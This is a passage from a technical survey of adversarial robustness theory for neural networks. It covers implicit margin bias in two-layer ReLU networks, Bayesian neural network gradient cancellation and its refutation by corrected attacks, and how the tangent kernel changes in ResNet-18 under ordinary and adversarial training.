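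A network that learns its features can also overfit harmfully when the signal is weaker relative to the noise. Fu and Wang cite a 2023 analysis by Li and Li in which a two-layer convolutional network gradually memorises the random noise in its adversarial training examples and then does badly on new inputs under attack.

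## Which solution gradient descent picks when features are learned

Many networks fit the training data, and in the lazy regime the NTK determines which one gradient descent reaches. No formula does this for networks that learn features, but researchers know a good deal about where training ends for two-layer ReLU networks. On several kinds of data, gradient flow ends at a fragile network even though a robust network of the same width exists.

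### The margin that training maximises

Multiplying all weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by 3 multiplies its score by 9 at every input and leaves its answers unchanged. A network that scales in this way is called homogeneous, and its answers depend only on the direction of θ, the list of all its parameters. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) and the exponential loss e^(−yf) never reach zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can always lower the loss further, so θ goes to infinity. The network's robustness depends on the direction θ takes as it grows.

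Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem that Lyu and Li and then Ji and Telgarsky proved. If gradient flow brings the total loss below 1, so that every training example is correctly classified, θ converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

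A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be even a local minimum. Gradient descent tends towards particular solutions even though this preference is not written into the loss, which is an example of implicit bias.

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is equivalent to maximising the smallest score for a given weight norm, so the literature calls it margin maximisation. For a linear classifier w·x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so small weights mean a large margin in input space. In a network with a hidden layer, the weight norm no longer determines how steeply the score changes with the input, and keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the examples far from the boundary.

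### A few orthogonal clusters

Take four perpendicular vectors μ₁, …, μ₄ of length 1 as the centres of four very tight clusters. The first two clusters have the label +1 and the last two have the label −1. One network that fits them uses a single unit per class, pointing in the average direction of that class:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mu_1+\mu_2)\cdot x\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mu_3+\mu_4)\cdot x\big).$$

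In the coordinates given by the four centres, μ₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0) and has a score of 1. An attacker lowers the first two coordinates by s and raises the last two by s. The first unit's output falls to 1 − 2s and the second unit's rises to 2s, so the score is 1 − 4s. It reaches zero at s = ¼, after a change of length √(4 · ¼²) = 0.5. With K clusters, half of them in each class, the score is 1 − Ks and reaches zero after a change of length 1/√K. Averaging shrinks the margin because the network responds to changes along all K directions at once, including those of clusters the input does not belong to.

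Now suppose each cluster has its own unit with a threshold, y_k·ReLU(2μ_k·x − 1). To turn the score at μ₁ negative, an attacker has to raise the coordinate along a negative cluster's centre above ½. The smallest perturbation that makes the score negative ends just past the midpoint between μ₁ and μ₃, at a distance of √½, about 0.71. No classifier can have a larger margin at both centres, since they are √2 apart.

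The robust network has much larger weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights w and bias b by a positive constant, and dividing its output weight a by the same constant, leaves the function unchanged, so the least the unit can contribute to ½‖θ‖² is |a|·√(‖w‖² + b²). The table compares the two networks with a third that has one unit per cluster but no threshold.

| Network | Distance to a wrong answer, K = 4 | The same, K = 100 | Smallest ½‖θ‖², K = 4 | The same, K = 100 |
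|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average direction per class | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, no threshold | 0.58 | 0.14 | 4 | 100 |
| One unit per cluster, with threshold | 0.71 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 224 |

The last two rows are a rescaled version of an example by Vardi and colleagues. Without a threshold, every input lies exactly where the units for the other clusters switch on, so an attacker can activate all the opposing units with tiny steps. In both columns for ½‖θ‖², the least robust network has the smallest value.

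### One perturbation for every trained network

The table compares three networks chosen by hand. Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the problem is fragile when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Their inputs have length √d, and the largest inner product between two of them is q in size. They assume that

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(q+1)}$$

and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples. A robust network then exists at any width of at least n. If q is at most d/2, it withstands every perturbation of length up to √d/8 around every training input. But at every stationary point, whatever the width, a single vector

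$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big),$$

flips the answer on every training input when the attacker subtracts it from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones. For d/3 perpendicular inputs, the length of z stays bounded as d grows, while the inputs themselves have length √d. Since z depends only on the training data, the same perturbation fools all two-layer ReLU networks to which gradient flow might converge.

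The proof uses the first-order conditions, which make each unit's weight vector a combination of training inputs,

$$w_j=a_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where s_ij is 1 if unit j is active at x_i and 0 if it is inactive (and something in between at the threshold). A unit with a positive output weight a_j is thus a sum of positive inputs minus a sum of negative ones, and a unit with a negative output weight is the reverse. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a step along −z lowers the input to every unit of the first kind and raises the input to every unit of the second.

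Raising the input to a unit has no effect while the unit is switched off. Vardi and colleagues show that the negative units cannot be far below their thresholds at a positive training input, so the first part of the step brings them all to their thresholds. The rest of the step lowers the score by at least 2. The negative units must respond this strongly because together they give the negative training inputs a score of −1. Every training input has a score of exactly ±1 at a stationary point, so lowering a positive input's score by 2 flips its sign.

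At d = 3,072, two random vectors of length √d typically have an inner product of about 55 in magnitude, so the condition limits n to about eight for random inputs. An extension covers data sets of any size, but it puts the same limit on the number of examples with a score of exactly ±1, and it proves only those examples vulnerable.

In experiments, networks were also fragile well outside the theorem's conditions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 units on up to d^1.5 random inputs, for d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92 per cent of the inputs had scores within 10 per cent of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these. With n = d inputs, the perturbation length required was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

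### Good generalisation with a poor margin

A result about training inputs doesn't show whether new inputs are vulnerable too. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, answer this for data in K Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The training set must contain at least K·ln²d examples and may be much larger than d. They prove that every stationary point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, at any width, so having far more parameters than examples doesn't harm ordinary accuracy.

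The networks at these same stationary points are fragile. If both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length O(√(d/K)) along Σ y_k μ_k changes the predicted class of almost all new inputs. By contrast, a network with one unit per cluster and a threshold withstands perturbations of length √d/8. When the clusters are very tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is just as accurate and withstands perturbations on the scale of √d.

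The conditions again allow few clusters at realistic dimensions. At d = 3,072, with perpendicular centres and clouds of radius about 1, the theorem covers at most nine clusters. If the clouds are as wide as the centres are long, even two clusters require d to be about 1.4 million. With nine clusters, √(d/K) is only a third of √d, and the theorem's bound includes an unspecified constant factor, so it may guarantee nothing at that size. Frei and colleagues also note that their assumptions make the data linearly separable, and they conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters.

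The construction of the robust network needs at least one unit per training input, or one per cluster. With one unit for each of n inputs of dimension d, the network has about nd parameters, the size at which the law of robustness allows a smooth fit to noisy labels. The proofs of fragility hold for any width and any starting weights, provided gradient flow reaches a small loss. Gradient flow can therefore converge to a fragile network even when the width is large enough for a robust one.

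The averaged network F, at least, is less fragile than lazy networks. Relative to the length of the input, F has a margin of about 1/√K, whereas lazy networks are vulnerable to perturbations on the order of 1/√d. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, these are 0.32 and 0.018, ignoring the constants in the lazy result.

### How the averages form

Frei and colleagues describe the limit of training but not how training reaches it. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) follow gradient descent step by step from small random weights. Their data consist of K clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, and their two-layer ReLU network has fixed output weights. They prove that each unit's weight vector approaches a nearly uniform average of cluster centres. Perturbations of order √(d/K) can change the resulting network's predictions, although a classifier exists that is robust to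 perturbations of order √d.

The training labels do not favour a more robust solution. A unit that responds equally to μ₁ and μ₂ does not distinguish the two clusters, but this does not hurt classification because both have the label +1. Li and colleagues therefore changed the labels. They prove that if a two-layer network learns to identify the individual cluster, and its outputs are then combined into a two-class answer, the classifier is robust at the scale √d, which is optimal. This method requires no adversarial examples, but someone has to know the clusters and label them. In their experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels made networks more robust under ordinary training. They also cite earlier work in which marking the parts of objects in training images had a similar effect.

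Li and colleagues call feature averaging one of the principal causes of fragility in deep networks, but the simple model does not produce fragility as severe as that seen in networks trained on photographs. The CIFAR-10 image used earlier has a length of 27.7. With ten perpendicular clusters whose centres have that length, averaging would leave a margin of 27.7/√10, or about 8.8, far above the usual test radius of 0.5. The margin would fall to 0.5 only with about 3,070 perpendicular clusters, nearly as many as the input has dimensions. Photographs of different classes are not perpendicular, and closer classes would have smaller margins even without averaging. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine features in more complicated ways than a linear average.

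### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, leave the labels alone and change the activation instead. In their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, a unit with weight vector w outputs

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees from w produces a quarter of the ReLU output.

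The power changes the direction in which units rotate early in training. When the starting weights are tiny, the units first rotate while remaining small, and only later grow. Suppose the training inputs are the cluster centres themselves. A unit with a positive output weight then rotates towards

$$\sum_{k:\ \mu_k\cdot w>0}y_k\,p\,\cos^{p-1}(\mu_k,w)\,\mu_k.$$

A unit between two positive centres might lie 30 degrees from μ₁ and 60 degrees from μ₂. With p = 1, both centres count equally, so the target lies 45 degrees from each and the unit rotates away from μ₁ towards their average. With p = 3, the squared cosines weight the centres in the ratio 0.75 to 0.25, so the target lies 18 degrees from μ₁ and the unit rotates towards that cluster. With p = 2, the target coincides with the unit's direction and the unit does not rotate, which is why the alignment theorem requires p to be at least 3.

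If the units settle on separate clusters, the trained function resembles Σ y_k·ReLU(μ_k·x)^p. It needs no thresholds because the power p shrinks small inputs. If an attacker raises fifty opposing coordinates by 0.1 each, the score falls by 5 with ReLU units but by only 0.05 with cubed units. Min and Vidal prove that, in high dimension, this function withstands perturbations up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for any p of at least 2 and any number of clusters K, provided that the clusters are tight enough. They also prove that the critical radius of the averaged network is about 1/√K.

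These radii are for functions written down by hand. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved the alignment result only for the early phase of training on the exact centres. They conjectured that sufficiently wide networks end up close to one function or the other, depending on p. Width matters because the pReLU function needs at least one unit per cluster. Their simulations, with 2,000 units and ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, agreed with the conjecture. Li and colleagues then proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting, with fixed output weights.

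In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) study data from a mixture of Gaussian clouds whose centres are perpendicular unit vectors and whose spread is the same in every direction. They determine the largest Euclidean attack that any classifier can withstand while remaining accurate, then prove that gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds a classifier that withstands it. Training uses no adversarial examples. Unlike the convergence proofs for adversarial training, the guarantee covers new data from the mixture.

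Real images do not follow such a mixture, and the evidence for them is experimental. Min and Vidal (2024) trained networks of 500 units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, a task with ten natural clusters in two classes. Networks with a larger p were more robust to attacks in the maximum norm and slightly more accurate. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that pReLU instead keeps the hidden units' responses more varied. They saw a similar gain on Caltech256 photographs after a pretrained network had converted the images into features that cluster more clearly. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) aims to use such structure inside pretrained networks to obtain certificates.

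### How long the limit takes

Even when the implicit bias leads to the best possible margin, training may approach it extremely slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for two training examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. These are the two examples from the width-2 illustration at the start. The network they train is

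$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2),$$

with the exponential loss. Once gradient flow classifies both examples correctly with an average loss below ½, it converges in direction to a network whose boundary lies at 0. Its margin of 1 is optimal, so in this case the margins in weight space and input space do agree.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η of at most 0.5 has the same limit. But for almost all starting weights with a loss below ½, the gap between the margin and its optimum shrinks only at the rate 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Late in training, each unit is active at only one of the two examples, and the boundary lies at

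$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator settles at a constant B that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows slowly because the exponential loss produces tiny gradients once the scores are large. A score u increases by about ηe^(−u) per step, so it grows like ln(ηt), and the denominator grows at the same rate. The boundary is therefore at about B/ln(ηt). With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the optimum after about 440,000 steps and within 0.01 after about 5 · 10⁴⁴.

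Of 10,000 simulated runs from a standard random start, 2,368 reached a low loss, and about a tenth of those had |B| ≥ 1. Because the biases started at zero, the boundary in the successful runs began exactly at 0. Training first moved it away from 0 and then brought it back very slowly.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, which is true for anyone who wants the last per cent of the margin. In the example with B = 1, however, the network has 90 per cent of the best possible margin after fewer than half a million steps. Their finite-time theorem, which covers a particular range of starting weights, guarantees a displacement of at least

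$$\frac{1}{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)}$$

from t = 7/η onwards. That is 0.024 at the earliest and falls from there, so the theorem rules out only margins that are within a few per cent of the optimum.

Slow convergence also affects the negative results. The theorems on stationary points describe the limit of infinite training. To get close to that limit, Vardi and colleagues drove the loss below 10⁻³⁰ by steadily increasing the step size. Ordinary training stops much earlier. The proof by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers a finite number of steps. The proof of the 1/ln t rate applies only to a network of width 2. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect the same slow dynamics in wide networks, which can contain such a pair of units, but have not proved it.

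## Averaging over infinitely wide Bayesian networks

Gradient descent produces a single network, which can be fragile even when more robust networks fit the data equally well. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks that fit the data. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that, in a suitable limit, these networks' gradients with respect to the input cancel when averaged, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

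The method starts with a prior π(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood π(D | w), which measures how well the weights explain the training data D. The result is the posterior, and the prediction is an average over it:

$$\pi(w\mid D)\propto\pi(D\mid w)\,\pi(w),\qquad \bar f(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi(w\mid D)}\,f(x;w)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(x;w_i).$$

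The N weight vectors w_i are random draws from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces draws that follow the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks. Variational inference (VI) requires less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent normal distribution for each weight.

### Slopes that cancel

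The argument of Carbone and colleagues has four premises.

- The inputs that can occur form a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space.
- The training data are unlimited, so they determine the right output everywhere on that surface.
- The network is infinitely wide and training reaches the global optimum, so every network in the average is exactly right on the surface.
- The prior favours no direction off the surface.

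If the possible inputs filled a whole ball around x, every network in the average would be right throughout the ball, and no attack inside it could succeed. Any weakness must therefore lie in directions that leave the surface containing the data, where the data don't constrain the network. For a network with slope v in such a direction at x, Carbone and colleagues construct a second network with slope −v by adding a function that is zero on the surface and has the required slope at x. An infinitely wide network can represent the sum. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they should have equal weight in the average, and their slopes cancel.

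A case with two input dimensions shows the mechanism. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+w\,x_2,$$

with all data on the line x₂ = 0 and w distributed symmetrically about zero. Every draw of w gives the same score on the line. At the input (1, 0) that score is 1. A draw with w = 5 reaches zero when an attacker lowers x₂ by 0.2, and a draw with w = −5 reaches zero when the attacker raises x₂ by 0.2. The average score is x₁, which does not depend on x₂ at all, so the attacker has to lower x₁ by 1.

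This result depends on w being symmetric about 0. If w were centred at 1, the average would be x₁ + x₂, and its slope would give the attacker a direction off the line. The 2020 proof has a gap here because it shows that a twin exists but not that the posterior gives it equal probability. If the weights that produce slope +5 were three times as probable as those that produce −5, the average slope would be 2.5.

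The 2020 theorem also concerns the slope of the loss, which is the wrong quantity for judging robustness. With a fixed label, the usual losses are never negative, so a loss of exactly zero at x is a minimum, where a smooth loss has zero slope. This holds for every network, without averaging. In the example, the draw with w = 5 is fragile, but if the label is 1, its squared error at (1, 0) and the slope of that error are both zero. An attacker would follow the slope of the score instead.

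### A proof for flat data

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation claim as a conjecture and prove a version of it for the score. They assume that the data lie in a linear subspace and use the Gaussian-process limit of wide networks with independent normal weights. In this limit the average score has the form

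$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients c_i depend on the training data. For fully connected networks, K(x, x_i) depends only on the three inner products x·x, x·x_i and x_i·x_i. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to the subspace, and move x to x + sv. The product x·x rises by s², and the other two do not change. The average score therefore depends on s only through s², so its slope at s = 0 is zero.

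This proof doesn't require unlimited data or a perfect fit, and it uses a normal prior instead of a flat one. But it requires the surface to be flat and to pass through the origin. Some border pixels in MNIST are black in every image, so the images lie in a subspace where those pixels are zero. If the colours are inverted, those pixels equal 1 in every image. Changing one of them also changes x·x_i, and in general the slopes no longer cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the slopes to cancel approximately on curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training inputs influence a prediction, but they do not prove it.

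They also tested how fast the slopes shrink with width, using networks with one hidden layer and data on the line x₁ = x₂ in the plane. For one noise setting, increasing the width from 16 to 512 units reduced the average slope off the line from 0.113 to 0.048 under HMC and from 0.434 to 0.123 under ordinary training. The slope along the line stayed at about 1.3 under HMC, so an attacker could still change the output by moving the input in that direction.

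### From zero slope to a safe radius

A zero slope at x does not guarantee any positive radius around x. Change the example to

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+w\,x_2-100\,x_2^2.$$

All draws still agree on the line x₂ = 0, and their slopes there still cancel. But the average is now x₁ − 100x₂², which at x₁ = 1 falls from 1 to 0 as x₂ moves from 0 to 0.1. An attack that starts exactly on the line has no slope to follow in the x₂ direction. The attack of Mądry and colleagues starts at a random point nearby, where there is a slope it can follow, such as −2 at x₂ = 0.01. The coefficient of s² in the Gaussian-process proof corresponds to the 100 here, and Bortolussi and colleagues give no bound on it.

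Cancellation is also incomplete when the average contains a finite number of draws. Suppose 700 pixels lie off the surface and each has an independent random slope with standard deviation 1. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the average size of a slope to about 0.08. An attacker who knows the draws and changes every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the score by 700 · 0.08 · 0.1, or about 5.6, which is more than enough to overturn a score of 1. If the network makes new draws for each prediction, knowing the old slopes doesn't help the attacker, and the same change moves the score by only about 0.26, in a random direction.

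*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. When the data lie in a hyperplane, they contain no information about first-layer weights perpendicular to it, so the posterior for those weights equals the prior. In the first example, w multiplies zero at every training input, so it keeps its prior distribution. The paper concludes that the Bayesian average is highly susceptible to shifts off the hyperplane, while the single most probable network is completely robust to them. In the example, that network has w = 0 because a normal prior favours small weights.

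Both results can hold because one concerns the slope at the surface and the other concerns shifts of finite size. A ReLU unit with input −1 outputs zero. If a shift adds a standard normal random amount to its input, its average output rises to 0.083, because ReLU cuts off the negative values and keeps the positive ones. Such changes do not cancel between draws. The comparison also suggests that penalising the size of the weights would fix this particular weakness with less computation. Ordinary training without a penalty leaves w at its random starting value, since the data never affect it, but the penalty shrinks it to zero without any averaging.

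### Experiments on digits and clothing

In practice, nobody has the exact posterior, unlimited data or a perfectly symmetric prior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is never reached and that there is no rigorous test of how close a given network is to it. They therefore examined finite networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Their HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.8 million parameters. As they averaged more draws, the gradient of the loss shrank, settling near zero after about 100.

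They then attacked 500 images, changing each pixel by up to 0.1. One attack took a single step along the sign of the gradient and another took 15 smaller steps. For comparison, a third attack moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table shows the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Data and method | Random changes | One gradient step | 15 gradient steps |
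|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Carbone and colleagues read these figures as evidence that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. The attacks did fail, but in three of the four rows random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. The HMC network on MNIST can't have a robust accuracy of 97 per cent, because random changes of the same size reduce its accuracy to 85 per cent. In three of the rows, 15 steps also did less harm than one, which is suspicious because a working multi-step attack should do at least as much.

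Bortolussi and colleagues later reported lower figures and added an ordinary network for comparison. At the same radius on MNIST, the multi-step attack failed on 86.4 per cent of images for HMC, 50.8 per cent for VI and 33.4 per cent for the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, at a radius of 0.05, the figures were 63.9, 58.1 and 41.0 per cent. The Bayesian networks were less accurate on unaltered images. On MNIST, accuracy was 91.4 per cent for HMC and 98.4 per cent for the ordinary network.

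They also tried an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and again found the Bayesian networks harder to fool. But this attack estimates the gradient from small differences between outputs, so it can also fail when the gradient vanishes.

In both papers, tests on more than 1,000 networks showed that wider and more accurate HMC networks were more robust to the one-step attack. If gradients vanish numerically more often in accurate, confident networks, the same pattern could appear without any gain in robustness.

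### Attacks that find the direction

Other researchers had already successfully attacked Bayesian networks by the time of the 2020 paper, estimating the gradient from several posterior draws, as Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found errors that weakened the attacks. They say explicitly that they do not dispute the theoretical analysis.

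They found three problems in the code of Carbone and colleagues. First, the attack applied softmax, the function that turns scores into class probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this reduces a prediction's confidence from 100 per cent to 23 per cent, which flattens the loss that the attack tries to raise. Second, the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the classifier's answer comes from the networks' averaged prediction. Third, the scores were so large that the computation overflowed and returned a gradient of exactly zero for many images.

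Feng and colleagues corrected the first two errors and divided the scores by 100 while they computed the attack. With 40 steps, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.2 per cent for HMC and 0.07 per cent for VI. They compare these figures with the original 97.0 and 93.8 per cent, but the radii probably differ. The original tests used 0.1, whereas the appendix to *Attacking Bayes* describes breaking these networks at 0.3, where ordinary networks also fail almost completely. The re-evaluation also concerns the 2020 figures, not the lower ones that Bortolussi and colleagues reported. The paper by Bortolussi and colleagues still defines the attack by averaging the gradients of the losses, which is the second of the three problems.

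Feng and colleagues also trained new networks, which allow a fairer comparison. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the same as in the 2020 tests, their HMC network kept 6.7 per cent accuracy under attack and an ordinary network of the same design kept 8.0 per cent. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6 per cent for HMC at this radius, though for a different architecture. On CIFAR-10, three approximate Bayesian methods kept between 4.2 and 5.3 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for ordinary training. The attack used only ten posterior draws per step but still succeeded against predictions averaged over 100 draws, so the averaged gradient in these networks contained a usable direction.

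At smaller radii, robustness depended heavily on the random seed and training settings, and the Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage. But the critics' HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so it may be much further from the infinite-width limit than the network with 1.8 million. They leave open how robust larger HMC networks would be.

A Bayesian network could still be useful if it were noticeably less certain about altered images, since a user could then reject them. Feng and colleagues tested this on an even mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected a growing share of the most uncertain images and averaged the accuracy on the rest. A perfect detector would score 87.5 per cent, random rejection 50, and the worst possible detector 12.5. Under an attack that first changed the answer and then lowered the uncertainty, HMC, the method closest to the exact posterior, scored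 60 per cent on MNIST and 41 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so it beat random rejection only on MNIST. The three methods that need less computation scored between 17 and 29 per cent on these data sets, so they mostly rejected the clean images.

### Changing the posterior

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) builds robustness into the inference itself by replacing the usual likelihood with one that accounts for perturbations, and reports the first non-trivial certificates for Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues object that the resulting distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. They also found the repeated softmax and the averaged gradients in the paper's code. These errors affect its measured accuracy under attack, but not its certificates.

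The same idea appears in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025), which derives bounds on the error on new data for both an ordinary and a robust posterior. In its experiments, the robust posterior consistently withstood attacks better than the ordinary one, even in linear regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats an ordinary Bayesian network as the undefended baseline and includes the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues among its tests. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua design more general gradient-based attacks, which can shift a particular prediction or distort the whole predictive distribution, including the uncertainty that a user might rely on to notice an attack.

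## Networks of practical size on real data

The theorems on lazy training, early stopping and adversarial training near the random initialisation all rely on the tangent kernel of the untrained network. For a finite network, one can compute this kernel at any stage of training from the gradients of the scores with respect to the current weights, and check whether it has changed. In image classifiers of ordinary size it changes substantially, and their robustness depends on that change.

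### How far the kernel moves

Evaluating the kernel on every pair from a few hundred images gives a matrix. Researchers usually compare the matrices K₁ and K₂ from two stages of training by

$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, read as long lists of numbers. For a perfectly lazy network it stays at zero. It is also zero if the kernel merely grows, so the size of the kernel needs a separate measurement.

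In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked this distance in ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Ordinary and adversarial training led to different kernels, but the two seemed closer to each other than to the initial kernel.

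They then measured how much robustness each kernel provides by itself. To freeze a kernel, they replaced the network with its linear expansion around the current weights. They subtracted the network's output so that this new classifier started from zero, and then trained it. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with attacks of size 4/255 in the maximum norm.

| Frozen kernel | Training on top of it | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
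|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ordinary | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| Initial | Adversarial | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1 | 41.4 |
| After ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2 | 57.5 |

The theorems use the initial kernel. With ordinary training, this kernel gives a poor classifier with no robustness, which agrees with the fragility that Wang and colleagues proved for lazy two-layer networks. With adversarial training, its accuracy is no better than random guessing among ten classes. This does not contradict the convergence proofs for adversarial training, because ResNet-18 is far narrower than they require. But a network of this size evidently does not become robust in the way those proofs describe.

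The 76.2 per cent is hard to believe, since adversarial training of the whole network reached only 51.8 per cent. Loo and colleagues attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step method of Mądry and colleagues, and warn that PGD is unproven against linearised networks. A stronger attack might lower several figures in the table, but it could not improve the initial kernel's poor result.

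Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, compared ordinary and adversarial training of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The kernel rotated further in adversarial training, then nearly stopped changing after a few epochs. In ordinary training its norm kept growing and became orders of magnitude larger, which the distance S does not measure.

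Adversarial training also gave more weight to the 20 largest eigenvalues. In infinitely wide networks, Tsilivis and Kempe found that the patterns with large eigenvalues, which training learns first, tend to be robust. This fits the theory of early stopping, in which late training adds the fragile part of the solution. Yet a classifier that used only the robust patterns of an ordinary kernel still wasn't robust, so picking the right patterns from a fixed kernel isn't enough.

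In the same paper, the infinite-width theory correctly predicted the weak points of wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate, which keeps them close to the lazy regime. The theory's formula for the trained function lets an attacker compute adversarial examples before training starts, without access to the weights, and these examples fooled the networks. However, Loo and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the initial kernel did not transfer at all to ResNet-18 trained in the usual way, so ordinary networks have different weak points from lazy ones.

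Once the kernel has settled later in training, the linear formulas might apply with the learned kernel in place of the initial one. The robustness proofs would not apply directly, because they rely on random weights that are independent of the inputs, and a learned kernel depends on the training data.

The kernel may also have to stand very still. In one experiment Loo and colleagues stopped adversarial training after ten epochs and continued on unaltered images. With the kernel frozen, the classifier reached 62.1 per cent accuracy under attack. When they let the kernel move by training the weights normally at a low learning rate, accuracy under attack was only 45.0 per cent. The kernel had moved by a distance of just 0.014, an angle of about 10 degrees. (Part of the gap could again come from the attack working less well on linearised networks.)

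In a longer training run, the kernel did not stay settled either. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-18 for 200 epochs under a common schedule that cuts the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, then very little from one epoch to the next until epoch 100. It changed sharply again after the first cut and kept changing until training ended.

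There may be some drift even in the quiet stretch, because this measurement compares only neighbouring epochs. A distance of 0.001 per epoch looks like zero on a graph, but it corresponds to an angle of 2.6 degrees, and 90 such turns in unrelated directions add up to about 24 degrees.

Li and colleagues report that different training methods produced nearly the same kernel during the first 100 epochs and clearly different kernels afterwards. They therefore used ordinary training for the first 100 epochs and adversarial training for the rest, which reduced training time from 18,000 seconds to 11,500. The resulting network was about as accurate and robust as one trained adversarially throughout. So robustness in these networks forms mostly during the late period of kernel change, which a theory with a fixed kernel leaves out.

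### Width under adversarial training

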